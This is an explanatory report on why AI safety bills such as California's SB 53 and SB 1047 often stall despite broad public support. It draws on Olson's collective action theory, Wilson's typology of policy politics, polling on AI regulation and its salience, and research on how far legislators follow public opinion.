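# Grassroots mobilisation and public support for AI safety legislation

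## Why would a bill that most people support fail?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence by putting duties on the developers of the most capable models. Developers may have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents, undergo outside audits and accept liability for damage. Legislators in several US states and in Congress have introduced such bills since 2024. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, yet governors have vetoed some of these bills, legislatures have weakened others, and many have never left committee.

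A common explanation is that the bills lack grassroots mobilisation, meaning ordinary people acting together to press lawmakers by writing, calling, visiting, marching or voting on the issue. Judging that explanation requires knowing how a bill can fail and why its supporters might stay silent.

### What the bills require, and where they can stop

California was the first state to enact a law specifically on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

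CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official digest, which lists developers' duties. A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a framework that describes how it applies national, international and industry standards. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and may not retaliate against those who do. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. None of these duties requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

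To become law, SB 53 had to get through a series of veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a bill. It went through committee and a floor vote in the state Senate, then the same steps in the Assembly. Because the Assembly had amended the text, the Senate had to agree to the changes before the bill could go to the governor, whose veto only a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override. Whoever controls a veto point can also demand changes before letting a bill through. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the enacted version has no such requirement.

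The federal process is longer. A House committee must approve a bill, the Rules Committee usually sets the terms of debate, and the House must pass it. In the Senate, the bill goes through another committee, and most legislation then needs 60 of 100 votes just to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president can veto it. At nearly every stage, a chair or party leader can stop the bill by not scheduling it, and it expires if the two-year Congress ends first. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* described the federal debate over guardrails as stalled on questions of innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government.

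The more stages a bill must pass, the more chances it has to fail. For example, a hypothetical bill with an independent 80% chance of passing each of eight stages would have about a 17% chance (0.8 to the eighth power) of becoming law. Real stages are not independent, but supporters still have to win at all of them because opponents can stop the bill at any one.

### Olson's argument

Veto points explain how a minority can stop a bill, but not why the majority fails to push back. The standard explanation for that comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many political scientists before him had assumed that they would.

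His argument starts with collective goods, which cannot feasibly be withheld from anyone in a group once any member has them. A safety law is one such good, because it protects a citizen who did nothing to win it as much as one who gave up every weekend to campaign. In a large group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to the result. A self-interested person therefore stays at home, since taking part requires a definite sacrifice for a benefit that will arrive, or not, regardless of what she does. The others do the same, so nobody campaigns for a law that would leave them all better off.

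Suppose a proposed rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people and would cost each of five firms $100 million. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, so the rule is well worth having. Suppose also that a serious campaign, for or against, costs $5 million.

Olson gives a condition for when one member of a group will pay for a collective good alone. Write *V_i* for the value of the good to that member, *V_g* for its value to the whole group, and *C* for its cost. The member has reason to pay if

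*V_i* > *C*, or equivalently *V_i* / *V_g* > *C* / *V_g*.

The second form compares a member's share of the group's gain with the cost as a fraction of that gain. For the firms, the "good" is defeating the rule. Each firm has a one-fifth share, and the campaign costs one hundredth of what the firms together stand to lose, so the condition holds easily. A single firm could pay for the whole campaign and still be $95 million better off if it worked. A citizen's share is only one hundred-millionth, while the cost is one two-hundredth of the public's gain, so the condition fails.

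Even a small donation costs the giver more than it returns to them. Suppose the bill's chance of passage rises evenly from zero to 100% as donations rise from zero to $5 million. A $20 donation then raises the chance by four in a million. That increase is worth $4,000 to the public as a whole, but only four thousandths of a cent to the giver.

Even if the rule were worth $10,000 to each person, as it might be to people who believed it lowered their own risk of death, the same $20 donation would bring the donor an expected benefit of only four cents. Olson allowed in a footnote that a movement whose followers expect incalculably large or infinite benefits could be an exception, because even a tiny share of such a benefit might outweigh what they give up by taking part.

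Altruism is a much bigger problem for the argument. A person who values strangers' gains at only one hundredth of her own would count that $4,000 as $40, and would be right to give. Olson conceded that this was logically possible but thought it rarely mattered in practice. His best evidence was that no major modern state has managed to finance itself by voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism. That shows altruism can't pay for an army, but it could still pay for a modest lobbying campaign, which needs a few thousand donors rather than everyone. Olson also thought the theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious groups, and a group that asks people to protect humanity has a good deal in common with those.

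Large groups are also harder to organise. Five firms can agree on a plan in one meeting, while millions of people need somebody to find them, get them to agree and pay a staff. Small groups have free riders too, and Olson expected them to spend less than would be best for the group, and the largest member to pay more than its share. But they still do some lobbying, while a large group may do none. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

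Large groups do organise when membership brings something that outsiders can't have. Olson called these rewards selective incentives, a term he also applied to penalties for staying out. The American Farm Bureau grew because farmers who joined got technical help from government agents, while those outside got it last or not at all. Its lobbying was a by-product of a membership built on that help. Anyone building a membership organisation, a group that depends on people who join, pay or take part regularly, has to find a similar benefit to offer. A staff-run group with a mailing list avoids that problem but has few people to call on.

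### Wilson's four types of politics

Laws with scattered beneficiaries and a few clear losers sometimes pass, although Olson's argument alone suggests they hardly ever would. In the 1960s, for example, Congress passed car safety legislation over the objections of well-organised businesses. To account for such cases as well as for industry victories, the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few or on many. He introduced this scheme in *Political Organizations* and, as Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* notes, developed it more fully in a 1980 volume on regulatory agencies.

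| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics: labour and management contest the rules on unfair labour practices | Entrepreneurial politics: car makers must meet safety standards |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: sugar growers receive price supports | Majoritarian politics: Congress creates Social Security |

Olson's pessimism applies most directly to the top right cell, where a law has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. Wilson called the politics there entrepreneurial because somebody, usually a politician or an activist, has to take up the cause of people who are not asking for it. According to the summary in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980), Wilson expected lawmakers to have much to win and little to lose from publicity, so they would blame the problem on a villain, preferably a corporation,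 and resist compromise because it would weaken the moral appeal. Wilson also thought that wholly new policies, unlike revisions of old ones, need a change in opinion first, which might come from a dramatic event, exceptional leadership, a new political elite or the slow build-up of ideas in the media.

AI safety bills seem to belong in this cell. SB 53, SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act all applied only to large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Their main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, goes to everybody. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, an undated teaching chapter from Princeton, says the future victims of gun violence are hard to organise because they don't yet know who they are. The same is true of the future victims of an AI disaster. The chapter's example of majoritarian politics is asteroid defence,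 which nobody opposes and no well-organised group promotes. An AI safety bill has similar beneficiaries, but some firms have a reason to fight it.

The fit is not perfect, because some costs can spread beyond the developers and some gains are concentrated. Investors may earn less, businesses that build on frontier models may pay more or wait longer for them, and taxpayers fund the officials who read the reports. An audit requirement creates work for auditors. SB 53 protects a particular group of employees and sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, which would be most useful to researchers who can't afford their own. Developers benefit too, since the law overrides city and county rules on how they manage catastrophic risk if those rules were adopted after the start of 2025. These side effects matter because Olson would expect people with a concentrated stake to be the ones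 who take part.

Gustavsson also pointed out that Wilson never settled what to measure costs against. When the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, a developer that already does so loses little relative to its current practice, but more relative to being completely free to stop. Two firms covered by the same clause could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to oppose it.

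The Princeton chapter looks at which sides have organised rather than how costs and benefits are distributed, on the ground that politics itself shapes who ends up bearing the costs. By that test, both the public side and the industry side were organised on SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official bill analysis, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Its sponsors also did not behave as Wilson's theory expects of moral crusaders, since the final text lacks the audits in the earlier draft. AI safety bills are probably best described as entrepreneurial politics with a small organised lobby on the weaker side. Olson's theory implies that the other side is formidable. He thought that business as a whole was too large a group to dominate broad national disputes, but that a handful of firms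 could be very powerful on a matter peculiar to their own industry.

### Support, salience and organisation

Support is what people say they want when asked, and salience is how much weight they give the issue against others, especially when they vote. Four in five voters can support a bill without it deciding how any of them votes. Organisation is whether anyone has brought the supporters together so that they can act.

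Olson borrowed an illustration from Samuel Johnson, who claimed that the English of the eighteenth century would vote overwhelmingly to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not give twenty shillings to make it happen. Voting takes so little effort that many people disregard it. Giving up money or evenings is a bigger sacrifice, which is why Olson thought that parties could win millions of votes and still have few active members. Answering a pollster takes less effort than voting, so a poll majority gives a legislator even weaker evidence of what people would sacrifice.

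About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks at gun shows, yet Congress rejected the measure several times. The Princeton chapter attributes this to how well the National Rifle Association is organised. But the association's members also care intensely about guns, and the defeat of a popular bill can't by itself show whether organisation or intensity caused it. The Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011 separate the two better, because many participants cared intensely but never agreed on a programme or a leadership. In the chapter's judgement, the protests had no effect on public policy.

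Organisations also differ in what they bring to a coalition. The chapter rates business interests high on money and low on votes, and mass membership groups high on votes and low on money. Public interest groups are cheap to set up but bring little money and few votes, although a large unorganised public may support them.

### How the public can affect a bill

Public support most obviously influences politicians through their fear of losing votes, which doesn't strictly require an organisation. In a 1971 appendix, Olson accepted the economist Richard Wagner's point that politicians who want votes may propose laws for groups with no lobby. He added that, judging by the laws democracies actually pass, being organised still matters a good deal. Voters also have to know whom to blame. Coglianese, writing on the economic theory of regulation, notes that voters have little incentive to learn about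 policy proposals, which limits their power to punish or reward politicians. Veto points make it harder to know whom to blame, because a committee chair can block a popular bill by never scheduling it, which leaves much less evidence for an opponent to use in an advertisement than a recorded vote against the bill would.

Legislators may also respond to information about their constituents, even when nobody threatens them. They can't know what people in their district think about most bills, and lobbyists have an incentive to describe public opinion in ways that suit their clients. Letters, visits and local polls can correct mistaken impressions. A member who had assumed that no constituents cared about AI might vote differently after learning that some do.

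A popular bill can also fail because it never gets onto the agenda. Most bills never get a serious hearing, but public alarm can move one up the queue. The Princeton chapter describes how train wrecks and mass shootings give advocates a brief opening, and how opponents respond by calling for further study until attention fades. An advocacy group is better able to use such an opening if it already has a draft bill and a sponsor, because the public will usually have moved on before anyone can write a bill from scratch.

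Finally, public support can give political cover to a legislator who already wants the bill. Industry lobbyists often provide such cover for their allies by supplying evidence of public benefit that a member can cite if a vote becomes controversial. Supporters of regulation can do the same with expert reports or polls, and a favourable poll is useful to a sponsor even if none of its respondents ever write to a legislator. MultiState suggests that a policy report stressing transparency and reporting may have made Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, feel able to put its findings into the bill. Using a report this way is close to an insider strategy, in which advocates seek a law through experts, briefings and bargains with officials and firms.

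## How much do people want AI regulated, and how much do they care?

Most Americans want more AI regulation, and pollsters who aren't promoting a bill have found this repeatedly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of adult citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose "too little", and so did even 43% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive. In June and July the centre put the question to 1,320 people, most of whom had also answered in the spring. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% chose "too little" this time, a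 rise small enough that it could be due to chance.

In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Annenberg's figure may be lower partly because its survey offered a middle answer, which is an easy choice for someone without a firm view. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40% said extremely urgent and 37% very urgent.

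Some of the highest figures are weaker evidence of public support than they seem. Public Citizen, which campaigns for a crackdown on AI, compiled polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). It cites a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Agreeing commits a respondent to almost nothing, because the statement doesn't specify the rules or their trade-offs. Gallup also found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, which is better evidence because it includes a trade-off. Public Citizen also cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, in which about six in ten adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go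 too far.

In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant falling behind China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would give China the lead in AI.

Much of the remaining polling comes from groups that campaign on AI, and some of their questions give respondents little room to disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Republican voters how the federal government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose neither. The poll offered no suitable answer for Republicans who wanted companies only to publish their safety plans, as SB 53 requires.

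Rival campaigners' polls also seem to give opposite results on preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Building America's Future, a conservative advocacy group, commissioned a survey of 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. *Fabrizio Poll* (Reyner, 2025) reports that 53% preferred one national standard and 33% preferred to let each state set its own. A few weeks earlier, *Poll* (2025) by Demand Progress, which leads a coalition against preemption, found that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a bill to preempt state laws.

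Both results can be true, because someone may favor a national standard and still object to losing state laws before one exists. When an AI Policy Institute poll offered that position in June 2026, half of likely voters chose to let states act until Congress did. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them from regulating AI.

### How wording moved opinion on SB 1047

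Supporters and opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, both polled on it within a few months, which makes it a good test of how much wording matters. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a poll that May, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test the most powerful new AI systems before release and add reasonable safeguards if a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. The description contained no objections, and 77% supported the proposal.

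Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, had YouGov put a very similar description to 1,136 registered voters nationwide in September. In its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. When YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject it, 80% said he should sign. The published results for that question have no "not sure" option, so some of the undecided presumably picked a side. The group used the 80% figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

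The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a very different poll just before the final floor votes. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) first told 1,005 likely voters that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then described SB 1047 as creating a new regulatory agency and exposing "small startup companies" to fines of tens of millions of dollars. It added that such regulation might drive companies and jobs out of California, and gave no argument for the bill. Support fell to 28%, with 46% opposed.

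Senator Wiener, the bill's author, called this a push poll, meaning one designed to change opinions rather than measure them. The Chamber replied that the question came from the bill's language on penalties. As The American Prospect pointed out, the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which makes the reference to small startups misleading. The supporters' description of the bill was also one-sided, though more accurate.

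The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, presented poll respondents with arguments from both sides. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that 59% of Californians supported the bill in July and 20% opposed it. After critics objected to its polling, the institute wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill in September and 25% opposed it.

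| Poll (2024) | Who commissioned or wrote it | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Co-sponsor's lobbying arm | None against | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Pro-regulation institute | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | California Chamber of Commerce | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | Co-sponsor | None against | 78% | 12% |
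| AI Policy Institute, September | Institute and Dean Ball | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The supporters' poll in May and the Chamber's in August both sampled likely California voters, yet their results differ by 49 points. Opinion almost certainly didn't move that far in under three months. Most respondents probably had no settled view of the bill and were reacting to what the pollster had just told them.

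The jointly written poll is the best guide to what Californians would think after hearing a short case from each side. Its opposing argument was about open-source AI and the concentration of power in the industry, which may mean little to most voters. But support was about the same in the July question, which used the more familiar warning that companies would leave the state. Whether people heard both sides seems to have mattered most.

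Support also depends on which part of a bill the pollster mentions. In the July survey, 74% backed safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53% backed the new state division that would oversee compliance. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure rather than opposed. This gives opponents of a safety bill a reason to focus their campaign on bureaucracy instead of risks such as biological weapons.

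### Safeguards, a ban or no rules

A majority for "more regulation" could include both people who want a safety report and people who want to stop AI altogether. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tried to separate these groups by asking 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation.

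About two-thirds of voters preferred standards to a ban when standards were an option, so the 63% alone could overstate public demand for a ban. The institute's questions on data centres had a similar result. 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative had mandatory safeguards.

The institute's wording probably exaggerated the margin over no regulation, because it described standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and no regulation as placing all responsibility on users. When the choice was between required and voluntary review, 22% chose voluntary, nearly three times the share that wanted no regulation, although 65% still preferred required review. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. A bill's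 sponsor can reasonably claim majority support from those results, but not a precise percentage.

### How much people care

People give AI much lower priority when they have to weigh it against other issues. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from early 2026 by a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) reports an early December survey in which 1,000 registered voters could choose up to five of 22 issues for the president and Congress to focus on. AI was chosen by 7%, while inflation and the cost of living was chosen by 57%. Each issue would have scored about 23% if voters had used all five choices and spread them evenly.

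These results look inconsistent with Fox's finding that nearly eight in ten voters consider AI regulation urgent. They also look inconsistent with Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, which reports that 81% think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The difference is mostly due to how the questions were asked.

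When a survey asks how important AI is, respondents don't have to choose between issues. They can call AI very important and say the same of twenty other issues, so every issue could score 90%. If they can name only one, the scores add up to 100% at most, and AI can gain only if another issue loses. Asking about AI directly also brings it to mind. Someone who hasn't thought about it for a month will still have an answer once an interviewer raises it, and few people like to dismiss a problem that sounds serious.

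New issues are even less likely to come up in open questions, because people have to think of them unprompted instead of choosing from a list. In December 2025, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans to name up to five government priorities in their own words (AP-NORC, 2025). About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care. Economic issues also lead when people choose from a list, however. Napolitan News Service (2026) has used both formats and found them at the top either way.

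Two later AP-NORC polls show that more people approve of AI regulation than consider it a high priority. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, published as the midterm elections approached, reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026) reports that in an October poll of registered voters, about four in ten wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about eight in ten for lowering the cost of living and roughly seven in ten for ending the war with Iran.

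The four in ten who gave the issue high priority in AP-NORC's poll are still a lot of people, about as many as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. But that figure can't be compared with Navigator's 7%, because AP-NORC's respondents could give high priority to as many issues as they liked. Blue Rose's ranking is better evidence that AI is becoming a higher priority, because it compares the issue with others over time.

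### Five different worries

People who say the government has done too little to regulate AI may be worried about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills, none of which is the main focus of an AI safety bill.

Jobs are among the most common worries. Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, though only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Blue Rose found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and argued that discussions of policy specifics, timelines and regulation were "missing the point" for voters. The firm's clients have an interest in economic messages that win votes for Democrats, but its advice fits the other evidence on jobs. A law like SB 53 would not help workers who lose their jobs to a safe,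 well-tested model.

About as many people worry about children's safety as about jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% expected AI to harm children's safety online and 58% expected it to harm employment. Public Citizen cites a February 2026 survey in which 86% of parents wanted the law to make chatbots warn minors before showing them content about violence, self-harm or abuse. A safety bill like SB 53 would not require such warnings.

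Opposition to data centres is partly about electricity bills. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 26% were unsure. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. Water use and noise were also common objections. The share of Annenberg's respondents who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. Olson's theory would predict more action on data centres than on safety bills, because a new data centre burdens a particular set of neighbours who can find each other. But a safety bill doesn't decide where companies build data centres or who pays for the power.

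When pollsters ask about AI catastrophe, which safety bills are designed to prevent, many people say they are worried. In AP-NORC's survey, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI as wanted it to protect workers. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% agreed Congress should ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. But that statement, like the one behind Gallup's 97%, is easy to agree with, and agreement doesn't show how worried people are about catastrophe compared with other harms.

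Many surveys don't ask about catastrophe. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas, none of which was catastrophic harm. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular request to policymakers, selected by 40% of adults, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Retraining and easier unemployment benefits followed. The seven options included a total ban on AI but no safety tests, audits or incident reports. The results show that economic remedies are popular, but not whether people prefer them to a safety bill.

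### What legislators can learn from the polls

The polls do show legislators that voters in both parties are open to regulating AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful because it surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In all of them, between 66% and 85% of Republicans supported a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Members who assume their own district is an exception are probably wrong. However, the tests and audits in that survey were for AI programs that make decisions about matters such as hiring and insurance, so support for them isn't support for rules on catastrophic risk.

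It is much harder to tell from a poll whether a vote on a safety bill would affect the next election. In a July 2024 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked Californians how their state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. While 38% said they would be more likely to vote for the representative and 16% more likely to vote against, 47% said it would make no difference. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the institute had just asked respondents a dozen questions about the bill. In an actual election, they would be thinking about prices, parties and candidates.

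AP reports that few Americans see either major party as having an advantage in handling AI. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%. This makes it easier for a Republican and a Democrat to sponsor an AI bill together, but neither party has much reason to fear losing voters to the other over AI.

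In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staffers, 6% put AI and data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. An aide with those expectations can accept polls showing majority support for AI regulation and still advise her boss to prioritise other issues.

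## Do legislators follow majority opinion when nobody organises it?

American legislators vote with the majority in their districts more often than they would by chance, but political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to public opinion. They know much less about technical proposals that few voters have heard of, such as most AI safety bills, than about issues prominent enough to attract pollsters.

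### Measuring influence

Researchers use two main measures. Congruence is agreement between a policy in force and what the majority says it wants, and some researchers apply the same test to a single legislator's vote and the majority in their district. Responsiveness is how strongly policy varies with opinion. Matsusaka (2025) defines it as the slope in a regression, which for votes on a bill would be

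*vote* = *a* + *b* × *opinion* + *error*,

where *b* is the responsiveness. If legislators ignored their constituents, *b* would be zero.

Policy can respond to public opinion without matching the majority's view. Suppose states pass a law only when more than 70% of residents support it. States with 80% support would have the law, and states with 60% support wouldn't, even though most residents there want it. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found a similar pattern in 2012, when they used national surveys to estimate each state's opinion on 39 policies. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

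The distinction matters for AI safety bills because support for regulating AI seems to be high nearly everywhere. If support barely varies from state to state, it can't explain why some states have passed a safety law and others haven't.

Even high congruence doesn't prove that the public has influence. A legislator who flipped a coin would agree with the majority half the time. Legislators may also already share their constituents' views, or may be listening to somebody else who wants the same thing. And politicians and interest groups work hard to persuade the public, so the public may be following them.

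### Average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups

Gilens and Page tried to separate the public's influence from that of other groups in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households made about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. The second group stood in for the truly rich, whom ordinary surveys rarely reach.

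The researchers also scored interest group alignment by counting the powerful lobbies and industries on each side. The score uses logarithms, so the first group to join an empty side moves it about eight times as much as the eleventh. This weighting reflects their assumption of diminishing returns, not a finding.

The preferences of average (middle-income) citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. When they put all three in one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two held neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens favoured it. The chance rose from about 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%. It was 16% when five powerful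 groups strongly opposed a change and none favoured it, and 47% when groups were strongly in favour. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy.

Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's method couldn't support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that middle-income citizens have almost no independent influence on policy. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two groups agree this often, it is hard to tell which one politicians follow. Bashir simulated data with the same correlations, but gave middle-income citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of the simulations, the method still estimated middle-income citizens' influence at essentially zero.

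The original model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The government made 23% of the changes that neither income group favoured, so much of what drives policy must be missing from the model.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to count how often the rich and the middle class got their way when they disagreed. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals and disagreed on the other 185. The rich got their way on 98 of those and the middle class on 87, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

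| Who wanted the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 (26%) | 58 |
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 (37%) | 67 |

These figures undermine the popular claim that the rich almost always win. But in 67 of the middle class's 87 wins, a change it opposed was not adopted, and most proposals fail anyway. The figures therefore don't show that average citizens can get a new law passed over the objections of more powerful people, which is what supporters of a contested AI safety bill are trying to do.

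Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) also concluded in *The Party or the Purse?* that researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent. They examined 49 Senate votes and accounted for both partisan bias and income.

For AI safety bills, the results on interest groups probably matter more than the argument about income. If rich and middle-income people both want AI regulated, it makes little practical difference which of them legislators listen to. But interest groups often want something different from the public. Across all the proposals, their positions were almost uncorrelated with the preferences of average citizens.

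Gilens and Page also compared business groups with mass-based groups, such as labour unions and AARP, which represents older Americans. Business groups had nearly twice the total influence, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each issue. Individual groups of the two kinds were about equally influential. This is encouraging for anyone building a membership organisation, but the mass-based groups in the data were among the most powerful in Washington, and a new AI group with a few thousand members would not be comparable.

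### The advantage of the status quo

The least disputed result in these data is that change is hard to get, even when people want it. Gilens and Page found that changes favoured by a narrow majority of the public happened about 30% of the time, and those favoured by 80% still happened only 43% of the time. Bashir calculated that the government adopted only 52% of the changes that at least 80% of affluent people favoured, compared with 47% for middle-income people.

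In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 78% of voters preferred mandatory AI safety standards to no regulation. Even with that level of support, 43% is probably too high a starting estimate of a federal AI safety law's chance of passing. Pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent, and the institute's respondents were not judging a settled bill.

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) took a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were trying to influence the federal government, and followed them for four years. They identified 214 sides across these issues (Baumgartner 2008, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*). *Lobbying and Policy Change* reports that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and that differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

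This seems to contradict the finding that interest groups have a lot of influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the positions of a few entrenched groups affect whether a policy passes, while the total resources on each side tend to cancel out. If so, extra spending by a coalition of smaller groups would do little to help pass a policy that the most powerful groups opposed.

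Money can also matter in ways that a comparison of contested issues would miss. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that money secures a place in Washington politics, and that the concerns of poor people hardly appear on the agenda. An issue with nobody to lobby for it would never have entered the sample. Existing policy may also reflect fights that well-funded groups won years earlier, and defending it takes less work than changing it. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of the status quo engaged in far fewer activities than challengers.

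An AI developer that opposes a safety bill in a state with no safety law is defending the status quo, and may need to do little more than delay the bill. The bill's supporters don't necessarily have to match the developer's budget, but they need enough money and staff to get the bill a hearing and keep working on it for several years.

### When legislators disagree with their constituents

Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, studied laws that citizens had challenged in state referendums. He compared each legislator's vote on a law with their district's vote on the same text. This shows what individual legislators did, which studies of whether a policy passed can't show, and it avoids the problem of loosely worded polls.

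His data covered 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten states. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. This rate is probably lower than for legislation in general, since people are more likely to challenge a law if legislators misjudged or ignored public opinion. Legislators sided with their district's majority 80% of the time on laws that voters later upheld and 49% of the time on laws that voters repealed.

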